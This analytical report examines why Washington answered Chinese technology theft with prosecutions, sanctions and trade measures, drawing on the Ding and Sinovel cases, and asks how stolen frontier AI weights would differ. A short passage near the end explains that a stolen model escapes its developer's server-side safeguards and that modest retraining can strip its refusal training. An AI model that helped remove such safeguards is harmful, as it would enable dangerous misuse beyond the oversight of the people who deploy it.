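# Why the United States answered Chinese technology theft only with legal and economic measures, and whether stolen AI weights would change that

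## Chinese technology theft and the levels of American response

Technology theft means taking another country's trade secrets or controlled technology without permission, by hacking, through insiders or by deception. The United States has accused China of doing this on a large scale for about two decades. American prosecutors have charged army officers, intelligence officers, employees of a private security firm, a state-owned company and an engineer at Google. Beijing rejects the accusation. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said in October 2026 that the country's achievements in AI had "nothing to do with" stolen trade secrets. Washington has responded with protests, indictments, sanctions, tariffs, export controls and the closure of one Chinese consulate, but never with force, as far as the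 public record shows.

The American response to Chinese technology theft has been much smaller than the harm officials describe. In late 2018 the head of the FBI's counterintelligence division testified that China's economic aggression, theft included, was putting it in a position to supplant the United States as the world's superpower. In *The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, the law scholars Goldsmith and Williams (2018) contrasted that testimony with the government's response. They likened the response to authorities proudly indicting a handful of burglars, and trying almost none of them, after burglaries that cost billions of dollars.

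Five explanations for the restraint are common. The harm was spread over many firms and years, it was hard to prove who was responsible, the United States also spies, the two economies depend on each other, and a harsher response might have escalated into war. All five were developed to explain responses to thefts of industrial secrets and personal data. Whether they would hold for the theft of a leading AI model is a separate question, and discussing it requires some terms.

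### The terms

American policy distinguishes between two kinds of spying. Commercial espionage is state-backed spying that gives stolen secrets to the state's own companies, as when Chinese hackers copy an American chipmaker's designs for a Chinese competitor. Washington treats it as illegitimate. Security espionage is spying for military or political advantage, such as the break-in to American telephone networks that investigators call Salt Typhoon. Washington accepts that all states do this, and does it itself. China nominally accepted the distinction in September 2015, when President Xi Jinping promised President Obama that his government would not support hacking for commercial gain. The distinction is less clear when a secret is useful to both a company and an army, as many chip designs and most powerful AI models are.

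A trained AI model is a file of learned numbers, called its weights. Frontier weights are those of the most capable models. Producing them requires a great deal of money, talent and computing, but copying them is no harder than copying any other large file. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

A company can also copy some of the ability of another company's model without obtaining its weights, by training its own model on the other model's answers. This is called distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese competitors of distilling their models by sending them questions in bulk. The legal status of distillation is less clear than that of ordinary trade-secret theft, according to a Polish news report, Nasz Dziennik's *USA* (2026).

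### Seven levels of response

A government that has lost technology to a foreign thief can do roughly seven things about it, in ascending order of severity:

1. Private protest. An official raises the theft with a Chinese counterpart, or the State Department delivers a formal complaint. This costs next to nothing, and outsiders hear of it only if one side talks.

2. Indictment. Prosecutors charge named people or companies in an American court. China does not hand over its officers, so a trial seldom follows, but the accused lose their anonymity and can no longer travel safely to countries that might arrest them.

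3. Blocking sanctions. The Treasury freezes whatever the target owns within American reach and bars Americans from dealing with it.

4. Tariffs and export controls. Tariffs tax Chinese goods at the border. Export controls cut off supplies, for instance through the Commerce Department's Entity List, a list of foreign organisations to which American technology may go only under a licence that the department usually refuses.

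5. Diplomatic expulsion. Washington sends Chinese diplomats home or closes one of their missions.

6. Covert disruption. American agencies secretly damage the thieves' computers, or the project that uses what they stole, in a way that the government can deny.

7. Armed force. The UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence against an armed attack, and few lawyers would count the copying of files as one.

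The order is only approximate, since tariffs on hundreds of billions of dollars of trade hurt far more people than closing a consulate. But measures at each higher level generally target the Chinese state more directly and are harder for Beijing to ignore.

The table sorts the main American responses since 2010 into these levels. Some also addressed concerns besides theft, and the table notes where the stated reason was something other than theft.

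| Date | American response | Level |
|---|---|---|
| January 2010 | State Department announces a formal protest after Google reports a break-in from China | Protest, made public |
| June 2013 | Obama raises commercial hacking with Xi at a summit in California | Private protest |
| May 2014 | Justice Department indicts five Chinese army officers for economic espionage | Indictment |
| April 2015 | Treasury gains the power to sanction foreign hackers | Blocking sanctions, threatened |
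| September 2015 | Obama obtains Xi's pledge against commercial hacking | Protest, with sanctions threatened |
| November 2017 | Justice Department unveils charges against three employees of a Chinese cybersecurity firm | Indictment |
| July 2018 | First tariffs of the trade war, which Washington justifies partly by technology theft | Tariffs |
| October 2018 | Justice Department charges two intelligence officers with stealing from thirteen American firms | Indictment |
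| October 2018 | Commerce Department puts the chipmaker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List | Export controls |
| November 2018 | Justice Department charges a state-owned company and three people over secrets of the chipmaker Micron | Indictment |
| December 2018 | Justice Department charges two members of the hacking group APT10 | Indictment |
| July 2020 | State Department closes China's consulate in Houston | Diplomatic expulsion |
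| April 2021 | FBI deletes hackers' back doors from American mail servers | Open disruption, under warrant |
| October 2022 | Commerce Department restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools, on military grounds | Export controls |
| January 2023 | Protecting American Intellectual Property Act becomes law | Blocking sanctions, authorised |
| January 2024 | Justice Department announces the removal of Chinese malware from hundreds of American routers | Open disruption, under warrant |
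| March 2024 | Justice Department charges the Google engineer Linwei Ding | Indictment |
| March 2024 | Treasury sanctions a front company of Chinese intelligence over attacks on infrastructure | Blocking sanctions |
| January 2025 | Treasury sanctions a company over Salt Typhoon | Blocking sanctions |
| January 2025 | Justice Department announces the removal of Chinese malware from about 4,200 American computers | Open disruption, under warrant |
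| October 2026 | State Department sanctions five Chinese firms and funds over Ding's thefts | Blocking sanctions |

The United States brought indictments early and often but was slow to impose blocking sanctions. The Treasury used its 2015 powers against hackers from Iran, North Korea and Russia. Goldsmith and Williams found that by the end of 2018 it had not used them against China for commercial theft, despite more than three years of threats. When it did begin to block Chinese property over hacking, trade secret theft was not the main charge. IBNS's *US Treasury sanctions China-linked hackers for targeting American critical infrastructure* (2024) concerns Wuhan Xiaoruizhi, a front company for the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and two Chinese nationals affiliated with the company. A later Treasury release, listed in the public database OpenSanctions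 as *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon*, also covered a hacker whom the department linked to a breach of its own systems. So Washington was willing to freeze Chinese assets over threats to infrastructure and over security espionage, which it calls normal between states, before it froze any over the theft of technology in the Ding case.

### How far "never" holds

Washington has openly responded to Chinese technology theft in at least two ways that went beyond the courts and trade measures. The usual summary, that it has used only those two, is therefore wrong if taken literally.

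The closure of China's Houston consulate is the clearest case of Washington punishing the Chinese state directly with technology theft as a stated reason. On July 21, 2020, the State Department gave China 72 hours to shut the consulate, the first it had opened in the United States after the two countries established relations in 1979. The department said it was protecting American intellectual property and Americans' private information, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo called the consulate a hub of spying and intellectual property theft. Consular immunity helps explain the choice of measure, because it makes consuls hard to prosecute for what they do in their posts but does not stop the host country from expelling them. Beijing responded within days by closing the American consulate in Chengdu, and the exchange stopped there.

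The FBI's malware removals are harder to place on the scale. In early 2021 hackers broke into Microsoft Exchange mail servers around the world. Microsoft attributed the first wave to a Chinese state group it called Hafnium. The hackers left behind web shells, small programs that let them return and control the servers, and many owners failed to remove them. The FBI obtained a warrant from a federal court in Texas, connected to hundreds of infected servers in the United States through the web shells, and commanded each shell to delete itself. Most owners learned of this afterwards. The FBI later used similar warrants to remove malware from hijacked home and office routers that the hacking group Volt Typhoon used to hide its traffic, and to delete PlugX, a file-stealing program, from about 4,200 computers.

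These operations were disruption in the sense that they destroyed tools the government traced to Chinese hackers. But they took place entirely on machines inside the United States and damaged nothing in China. A judge approved them in advance, and the Justice Department announced them. Technology theft was not always the concern, since American officials believed that Volt Typhoon was preparing to sabotage infrastructure in a future conflict.

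Outsiders know very little about covert replies. In its 2018 Cyber Strategy, the Defense Department promised to "disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source", including activity well short of armed conflict, and the first Trump administration loosened the rules for American cyber operations at about the same time. Goldsmith and Williams point out that this wording covers, at least in principle, operations inside China against people who hack American companies. They found no public evidence of how far any such operations had succeeded. One covert campaign against China has since become public. Former officials told Reuters in 2024 that President Trump had authorised the CIA in 2019 to spread stories on Chinese social media to turn opinion against the government. They described it as an answer to China's own influence operations abroad, not to theft.

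Because covert operations are secret, nobody outside the government can say whether American agencies have wiped or corrupted stolen files on Chinese servers or wrecked a hacking unit's machines, how often they did so, or whether technology theft was ever the reason. There are two reasons to doubt that they did much of this, though neither is proof. Hacking of American companies continued at a high rate, which at least suggests that any secret campaign achieved little. A secret response also does nothing to deter third countries, which see the theft but no response, so a government that wanted deterrence would have had some reason to disclose it. A missile strike on Chinese territory, by contrast, could not have stayed secret. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the usual one, which is that the United States has not used armed force against China over technology theft and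 has not publicly acknowledged sabotage there for that reason.

### The Ding case

No court has yet dealt with the theft of frontier AI weights by China. The closest case is the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He took information about the infrastructure Google uses to train and run its models, but not a model itself. He did this as an insider, without hacking.

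According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. While still employed by Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, and then founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build systems for training large AI models. A Zhisuan document from November 2023, quoted from the indictment in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, cited experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors also alleged that while in China, he had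 an intern use his Google badge so that he would seem to be in the office. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

Prosecutors indicted Ding in March 2024 and expanded the charges in February 2025 to seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison per count, and prosecutors must show that the thief meant to benefit someone other than the owner. Economic espionage carries up to fifteen years per count, and they must also show that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. For this they relied on Ding's application to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote of helping China to reach the international level in computing power. They also presented evidence that he meant to assist two entities controlled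 by the Chinese government. On January 29, 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him on all fourteen counts, and the FBI announced the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

Less than seven months after that conviction, on August 20, the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the seven espionage counts but let the seven trade-secret counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding had a benefit to the Chinese government in mind during the uploads, because Ding applied to the talent programme months later, in late 2023. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

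On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to twelve months less one day, followed by two years of supervised release. Atkins (2026), in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*, reported that prosecutors had asked for nearly six years, while the defence wanted three months of home confinement. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the sentence exceeded the standard range of zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what he called a systematic and brazen attempt to take Google's property. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* adds a fine of $25,000 and restitution of more than $189,000. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

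The light sentence is limited evidence of how a court would punish the theft of a working frontier model, which would cause a far larger loss. This thief was clumsy and, on the evidence at trial, never built the supercomputer he advertised. The acquittal may matter more, because prosecutors had the files, the accounts, the investor presentations and the defendant, and at trial they still could not connect the theft to the Chinese state in a way that satisfied the judge.

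### The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act

Congress had meanwhile authorized sanctions that do not require a conviction. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law on January 5, 2023, requires the President to sanction foreign persons who he determines have knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft poses a significant threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy. According to *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, the Act also covers those who gave significant support to the theft, companies that the thieves own or control, and the chief executives and board members of the companies involved. The President must impose at least five of twelve possible penalties on a company, including blocking its property,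 placing it on the Entity List, banning American investment in it, and banning banking and foreign exchange transactions. For an individual, he must block property and refuse a visa.

The President's duty begins only once he has made his determination, so "must" is weaker than it looks. For three years no President imposed a sanction under the Act. The first came on February 24, 2026, against a Russian target, although the Act's Senate sponsors had China mainly in mind. The US State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) covers Operation Zero, which sells software exploits to customers including the Russian government. Operation Zero had acquired eight exploits from Peter Williams, a manager at an American defence contractor. Williams pleaded guilty and received 87 months in prison, about seven times Ding's sentence.

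On October 19, 2026, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese targets over Ding's thefts: his company Zhisuan, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. The Treasury listing in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026) gives the penalties for the MiraclePlus funds. Their property is blocked, although imports of goods from them remain legal, and they lose access to large American loans, dollar payments, foreign exchange and American investors. The department had earlier chosen the same five penalties, the legal minimum, for Operation Zero, and it did not use the Entity List against the MiraclePlus funds.

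The sanctions probably have little practical effect on Zhisuan, a small start-up whose founder faces prison. MiraclePlus, which has backed some of China's most promising AI and robotics companies, has more to lose. Lu Qi, a former senior executive at Microsoft and Baidu, runs the firm, which is the successor to the Chinese branch of the American incubator Y Combinator. The State Department says that MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies having invested and says that Washington gave it no warning. Beijing called the sanctions egregious and promised "necessary measures", without naming any.

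Washington has therefore used the Act against Chinese firms over AI technology. None of the five targets is a government body. The State Department sanctioned private businesses connected to one man, which is about as high as the evidence in the Ding case reached.

### When a response is worth making

Each of the five explanations for American restraint amounts to a claim that some response was not worth its price. A single inequality makes them comparable. It is this report's own device, not a formula that any government uses. A response is worth making when

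p × d × H > C + q × E

The left side is the expected gain from the response. H is the harm the theft does, and d is the share of that harm the response would prevent, either by stopping the thief from using what he took or by discouraging the next theft. The variable p is confidence in the attribution, meaning the finding of who carried out the theft and on whose orders. On the right side, C is the cost of the measure itself and of any ordinary retaliation, such as a tariff or a closed consulate. The variable q is the chance that the exchange escalates into something much worse, and E is the damage if it does. All of these values are Washington's beliefs at the time of the decision, and they may be wrong.

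Invented numbers can illustrate this. Suppose a theft does 100 units of harm and Washington is 90 per cent sure who did it. An indictment might prevent 1 per cent of the harm, an expected gain of 0.9 units. If it causes a loss of 0.2 and carries no real risk of escalation, it is worth making, even though it leaves nearly all the harm in place. A strike on the facility that uses the stolen technology might prevent 30 per cent, an expected gain of 27. But if the strike and the retaliation for it caused a loss of 20, and there were a one in ten chance of a war that caused a loss of 5,000, the expected loss would be 520. The theft would have to do more than nineteen times as much harm for the strike to be worthwhile, or about thirty-five times as much if confidence in the attribution fell to 50 per cent.

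Because p, d and H are multiplied together, there is almost no case for acting if any one of them is near zero, even if the others are large. C and q × E are added, so either can be large enough to rule out a response by itself. A severe measure that passes the test may still be the wrong choice, because a milder one may pass by a wider margin. The value of d can also be negative. Goldsmith and Williams argue that publicising thefts without punishing them tells other countries that the United States cannot or will not retaliate, and so encourages more theft. If they are right, an indictment that leads to no punishment can increase the harm it was meant to reduce.

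The argument from diffuse harm applies to H. Losses spread across hundreds of firms over twenty years may be enormous in total, but each time officials decided how to respond, they were considering one company's loss, and often a disputed estimate of it.

Uncertain attribution affects p, which depends on whom the response targets. Judge Chhabria was satisfied that Ding stole Google's secrets, but not that he did it for the Chinese government. So p was close to one for a measure against Ding and much lower for a measure against Beijing.

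America's own espionage affects C. If a rule let states answer spying with sabotage or force, other countries could apply it to America's many spies. Economic dependence also affects C, because Beijing can inflict losses on American companies that need Chinese customers or suppliers.

The fear of escalation concerns both its probability, q, and the harm it would cause, E. Between two nuclear powers, E is so large that even a small q is a strong reason against using force. A related argument, which concerns d, is that force would achieve little even if it were safe, because bombing a building does not delete copies of a file stored elsewhere.

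## Harm that was spread out, slow and disputed

According to the argument from diffuse harm, no single Chinese technology theft caused a loss large enough to demand a strong response from Washington. A recruited insider copied one firm's turbine software, and other thieves dug up inbred corn seeds in Iowa that contained two companies' trade secrets. The damage from such thefts usually appeared years later, when contracts went to a competitor. H in the inequality above was therefore small each time Washington decided how to respond.

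### How the losses stayed out of sight

There were many victims, and they had little in common. In 2013 alone, the FBI privately told 3,000 American companies that hackers had broken into their networks, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US hacking charges against China for economic cyber-spying*. That year the security firm Mandiant reported that one Chinese army unit had stolen from 141 companies, 115 of them in the United States, across 20 industries. The May 2014 indictment of five officers from that unit covered only a few victims, including Westinghouse, US Steel and Alcoa.

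Many victims had no reason to notice for years. According to Lyons's *Written Testimony* to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026), a thief usually needs time to turn a stolen design into a product, and the product needs time to win customers, before the American firm loses contracts or has to cut its prices. An executive who answers to shareholders every quarter sees no emergency on the day of the theft, and by the time the losses appear in the accounts, the competitor has already absorbed the technology. Some firms also took a calculated risk. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in *How Much Have the Chinese Actually Taken?* (2018) that companies expected to move on to the next generation of a technology before Chinese rivals could sell the last one. He thought this had partly worked while China was poorer.

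The delay also makes it hard to say what caused a loss. Lyons, a former CIA officer whose organisation helps companies defend themselves against economic espionage, cites the Canadian telecommunications firm Nortel. Hackers linked to the Chinese army had access to Nortel's systems for nearly a decade, and the company went bankrupt in 2009 while the Chinese firm Huawei was growing. But Nortel had also suffered an accounting scandal and the collapse of the telecoms boom, and nobody has shown how much of its failure the hackers caused.

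Companies that do discover a theft often keep it quiet. The IP Commission (2017), a private panel led by a former director of national intelligence and a former ambassador to China, found that victims feared disclosure would hurt their market value and their ability to attract investment. Lyons adds that they fear Beijing will shut them out of the Chinese market or disrupt their supplies. Victims also gain little by reporting the crime. They bear the cost of cooperating with a long investigation, the Treasury keeps any fine, and a civil judgment is worth little against a Chinese firm with no American assets.

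American accounting rules make it easier for companies to stay silent about theft. According to Lyons, a company has to disclose a possible loss only if the loss is probable and the company can estimate it. Few companies can estimate what a stolen design will earn for a competitor over the next decade, so the theft stays out of the accounts. Lyons says that the Justice Department brings ten to twenty economic espionage cases a year, against thousands of incidents. He gives no source for the number of incidents, and he wants Congress to give companies that report thefts a share of the fines. Still, the Commission had described much the same incentives to stay silent nine years earlier.

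Officials in Washington did know that the problem was large. Lewis told the Monitor that an internal government review in 2011 had found more economic espionage by China than by all other countries combined. The Obama administration responded with private talks, and by early 2013 it had agreed with Beijing to set up a working group on hacking. But there was no particular theft, with a date and an agreed cost, that made a harsher response seem urgent.

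### Where the billions come from

Politicians have tried to supply the missing total. Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, submitted a statement for a hearing on April 22, 2026, that China steals intellectual property worth $400 billion to $600 billion a year, or about $5,000 per American taxpayer. The statement, in the committee's *Grassley Sounds the Alarm on Chinese Theft of American Intellectual Property* (2026), gives no source for the figure. IANS's *US flags Chinas IP theft as security threat* reports that Senator Thom Tillis gave the same range at the hearing, while Senator Richard Durbin put the cost at $225 billion to $600 billion.

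Durbin's range is the IP Commission's, from 2017. The Commission added up three kinds of loss:

| Kind of loss | Low estimate | High estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit and pirated goods | $29 billion | $41 billion | A fifth of the estimated value of the fakes, on the assumption that the rest replaced no genuine sale |
| Pirated software | $18 billion | $18 billion | 0.1 per cent of American GDP |
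| Stolen trade secrets | $180 billion | $540 billion | 1 to 3 per cent of American GDP |
| Total | $227 billion | $599 billion | Rounded to 225 and 600 |

These figures cover thieves of every nationality, although senators now attribute the whole sum to China. They also include much that is unrelated to espionage, such as counterfeit goods and unlicensed office software, but exclude patent infringement, for which the Commission found no reliable data. They do not list hacking separately.

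Trade-secret theft makes up about 80 per cent of the low total and 90 per cent of the high one, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the claim that it costs 1 to 3 per cent of GDP. That claim comes from a 2014 study by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers and CREATe.org, an industry-backed centre. They could not measure the theft directly, so they used proxies. The economist Stephen Roach objected that these included drug trafficking, corruption, occupational fraud and illicit financial flows. The reasoning behind the proxies is that different hidden crimes probably cost similar shares of the economy. If Roach has described the method correctly, trade-secret theft could double or stop and the estimate would hardly change.

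The lawyer Mark Cohen, who was the first intellectual property attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, quotes Roach's objection in *The 600 Billion Dollar China IP Echo Chamber* (2019), a post on his blog, China IPR. He also objects that writers often assign China 87 per cent of the losses because 87 per cent of the counterfeit goods that American customs officers seize come from mainland China or Hong Kong, even though seizures of goods such as watches and shoes are not evidence of who steals chip designs.

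Cohen also traced where the numbers came from. When he served in Beijing between 2004 and 2008, the usual estimate in Washington was $200 billion to $250 billion a year and 750,000 lost jobs. It seems to have come from a 1998 estimate that fakes made up 5 per cent of world trade, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development later cut to under 2 per cent. Cohen admits he used the $250 billion figure himself to argue for a higher diplomatic rank. In *Practical Proposals to Address Intellectual Property Misappropriation from China*, Cohen (2026) told the senators that he later resigned as an adviser to the IP Commission partly because he believed the data was overstated.

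The lower end of Grassley's range may have a different origin. In November 2015 William Evanina, then the government's senior counterintelligence official, said that economic espionage through hacking cost the country $400 billion a year. The Commission repeated this figure because it had found no evidence against it. The upper end, $600 billion, was about 3 per cent of an $18 trillion economy. Grassley himself put American GDP at $29 trillion in 2024, and 3 per cent of that would be $870 billion. The unchanged figure suggests that people are repeating it rather than measuring losses. It has also gained authority, since *China's Epic Campaign to Steal America's Secrets*, a book review in Homeland Security Newswire, calls it an FBI estimate.

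More cautious attempts have produced much smaller figures, or none. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in 2010 that it could not estimate the economic effects of counterfeiting and piracy. The US International Trade Commission asked firms about their losses from Chinese infringement of all kinds and estimated a total of $48.2 billion. Its range was $14.2 billion to $90.5 billion because many firms could not calculate their losses. Lewis put losses from Chinese cyber espionage alone at about $25 billion a year. He started from about $100 billion a year in American losses to cybercrime, attributed roughly a third to the theft of intellectual property, and attributed perhaps three-quarters of that third to China. He added that the total over two decades might reach $600 billion, which senators now give as the figure for a single year.

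All of these estimates could be too low. Some thefts stay hidden because the victims do not disclose them, and Cohen points out that most estimates omit unpaid licence fees and technology that Beijing forced foreign firms to hand over. *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft*, a policy paper, concludes that the true figure is in the hundreds of billions of dollars. But it relies partly on a 2014 study of cybercrime by CSIS and the security company McAfee, and notes that a later report for the European Commission drew on the same study. Agreement between estimates that share a source is weak evidence that they are right.

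There is also no agreement on what to measure. Puntney's *Chinese Cyber Economic Espionage* (2016) cites a government report that distinguishes what a company spent developing a technology from what it could have earned with it. The two can differ greatly, and for some stolen information, such as a negotiating strategy, neither figure exists.

Officials considering a response therefore had estimates of H that differed by a factor of more than twenty. This uncertainty did not rule out strong measures such as tariffs. Cohen notes that the Trade Representative's report on Chinese practices, the legal basis for the 2018 tariffs, referred to the Commission's figures. A tariff suits diffuse harm because it falls on a whole economy and nobody has to connect it to a particular theft. Sabotage and armed force need a specific target, which officials could not identify from a national total built from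 percentages of GDP.

### The theft from American Superconductor

Sinovel's theft from American Superconductor (AMSC), a Massachusetts company, is a useful test because the harm was concentrated and fast. AMSC made the software and electronics that control wind turbines. Sinovel, a Beijing turbine maker partly owned by the Chinese government, provided about three-quarters of AMSC's revenue. In March 2011 Sinovel owed AMSC more than $100 million for goods and services already delivered and had contracts to buy over $700 million more, according to the Justice Department's *Sinovel Corporation and Three Individuals Charged in Wisconsin*.

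Sinovel found a cheaper way to get the software. Two of its employees recruited Dejan Karabasevic, the head of automation engineering at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary. GBH (2018), a Boston broadcaster, reports that prosecutors alleged a $1.7 million contract that roughly doubled his salary. On March 7, 2011, he downloaded source code from a company computer in Wisconsin to one in Austria. The following month, AMSC told its staff that Sinovel had refused a shipment and would not pay its debts. AMSC's revenue fell from more than $100 million in the first three months of the year to $9 million in the next three. Over the following years, its workforce shrank from nearly 1,000 to fewer than 300.

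Prosecutors had unusually good evidence. Sinovel had installed software compiled from the stolen code in several turbines in Massachusetts, and the Americans who built the turbines cooperated with investigators. Sinovel argued in court that AMSC had not fulfilled its contract, and that no evidence showed Karabasevic had taken the code without permission. A grand jury indicted the company in June 2013, and a jury convicted it in January 2018. The judge sentenced it that July, more than seven years after the theft.

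The court found that AMSC had lost more than $550 million, according to the Justice Department's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*. Prosecutors said the company lost more than $1 billion in shareholder value and almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce. The court fined Sinovel $1.5 million, which it said was the legal maximum and which was less than 0.3 per cent of the loss it had found. In 2013 prosecutors had said the fine could be twice the loss on each count, which would have exceeded $1.6 billion. Sinovel also agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million in restitution, about a tenth of the loss. AMSC had sought more than $1.2 billion in Chinese courts, according to BloombergQuint's *Sinovel Must Pay $59 Million as Punishment in Trade Secrets Case*. When Sinovel was sentenced, the two Sinovel employees were living in China and Karabasevic was living in Serbia.

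AMSC complained to the Chinese government, the Obama administration and Congress. Washington knew that one company had suffered a huge and immediate loss, and it knew who was responsible. It still went no further than a prosecution, so it is hard to believe that diffuse harm alone explains the restraint.

A defender of the explanation can reply that a billion-dollar loss ruins a company but barely affects a country whose economy was then producing about $15 trillion a year. This is a good reply, but it changes the argument. The explanation then depends on whether a theft concentrates its harm on the nation, and even the near-destruction of a promising manufacturer did not do that.

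### Whether thieves can use what they steal

Theft may also do less harm than the volume of stolen data suggests, because a design is often of little use without the skills behind it. The political scientist Jon Lindsay made this argument about Chinese hacking in *The Impact of China on Cybersecurity*. He and Tai Ming Cheung, a specialist on China's defence industry, distinguished between acquiring information, absorbing it and applying it, which alarming estimates tend to treat as one task. Stolen files have to reach someone who understands them and has the right machines, materials and suppliers. Much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning that engineers have learned it by practice and never written it down.

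In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli similarly argue that modern weapons have become so complex that they are harder to copy than weapons were a century ago. Imperial Germany quickly built battleships to match Britain's new dreadnoughts, but China had much more trouble matching the American F-22 stealth fighter despite extensive espionage, particularly because of its weakness in jet engines. On this view, many thefts do almost no harm. Lewis partly agrees, since he counts the loss as zero when a thief cannot turn what he took into a product.

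The best quantitative evidence on the other side comes from East Germany. Its foreign intelligence service ran informants in West German companies, and its records of what they sent survived the state. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) compares the amount of information East Germany received about each industry from 1970 to 1989 with later changes in the productivity gap between East and West in that industry. It measures total factor productivity, the output from a given quantity of labour and capital. If the stolen information was useless, the gap should have narrowed no faster in industries that the spies covered heavily than in others.

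Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without East Germany's industrial espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage* reports similar results for output per worker, a simpler measure. Citing an earlier version of the study, ITIF (2020), an American technology think tank, puts the cost of the spying at €11 million and the return at €5.8 billion, and reports a 41 per cent gain in productivity in electronics.

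But the study also partly supports the absorption argument. A few high-quality pieces of information produced most of the gain, so most of what the informants sent was worth little. The gains were largest in industries where East Germany was already close to the West German level, as one would expect if a thief needs skills of his own. And espionage did not rescue the East German economy. ITIF puts West German productivity at 3.6 times the East German level by the end of the Cold War. The published estimate implies that the ratio would have been a little over four without the spying.

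The study does not show what West German firms lost. East Germany was a planned economy that competed little with them in world markets, so it could gain a lot while they lost little. China sells to the same customers as the American firms it copies, so those firms' losses could be much closer to China's gain.

No one has made a comparable measurement of the harm Chinese theft did to American firms. Glitz and Meyersson had the thief's own records, and nobody outside the Chinese government has China's. Researchers also have to separate the effect of theft from the other things that helped Chinese industry, including subsidies, a huge home market and, increasingly, its own inventions. In his 2026 testimony, Cohen said the "very large" claims of losses had "limited empirical support". In *Beyond the China IP Theft Narrative*, Borges (2026) considers theft important but not enough to explain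 China's relationship with intellectual property today.

The absorption argument is therefore strongest for complex hardware in fields where China is far behind, and it weakens as China catches up. It applies poorly to software, as the Sinovel case illustrates. Sinovel already built turbines, and it hired an engineer who knew the code. AMSC alleged that the stolen program ended up in more than 1,000 turbines.

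### What would differ with a weights file

The theft of frontier weights would resemble the AMSC case more than the slow leak of industrial designs. One company would normally own the weights and would lose control of them in a single event, which investigators might be able to date. A thief with enough chips could run the model without building a factory, so the long delay between theft and use could shrink to weeks or less. The thief would need engineers to operate the model and more skilled ones to improve it, but the weights would already contain much of the knowledge that went into training it.

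An AI company might still keep a theft quiet to reassure its investors. The size of the loss would remain open to dispute, perhaps more than with earlier thefts. The company would still have its copy of the model and could keep selling access to it, so its lost sales might be modest even if the national loss was severe. To measure the national loss, officials would have to estimate a change in the balance of power between the United States and China, which courts and accountants have no method for doing.

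Other ways of taking AI technology still cause harm that is spread out, slow and disputed. In April 2026 the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of using tens of thousands of proxies to distil American models, according to Fox Business' *White House accuses China of 'industrial-scale' AI technology theft*. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told the Senate hearing that hackers had taken "algorithmic secrets" from OpenAI's internal communications. Such losses could shrink an American lead considerably without any one of them being large enough to force a decision.

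## Whether stolen frontier weights would be a decisive loss

A theft of frontier weights would not be a large loss for the country merely because it hit one company all at once. The loss would be decisive if it shifted the balance of power against the United States and the United States could not recover in time. That would happen only if the thief could use the weights to achieve something important before it would have built an equally good model itself.

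### What the thief would get

The developer could not see what a thief asked the stolen model and could not cut him off. Many safeguards are separate programs that screen questions and answers on the developer's servers, so they would not apply to the stolen copy. The developer also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. That training is part of the weights, but a modest amount of further training can undo most of it.

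The thief might also get a model that the public cannot use. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Anthropic offered Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models for hacking, only to selected organisations for defensive work.

Much of what the thief would gain comes from costly trial and error. American developers now use more than half of their computing for reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. The share was a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A thief would get the results without paying for that work, and he could distil the stolen model as much as he liked. Anthropic says its latest defences have cut the data that distillers collect through its public services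 by 90 to 99 per cent, but those defences would not work against someone who runs the model on his own machines.

Stealing the weights would not give the thief any chips or the next version of the model. Unless he also stole the developer's code, data and training methods, he could adjust the model but might not know how to build a better one.

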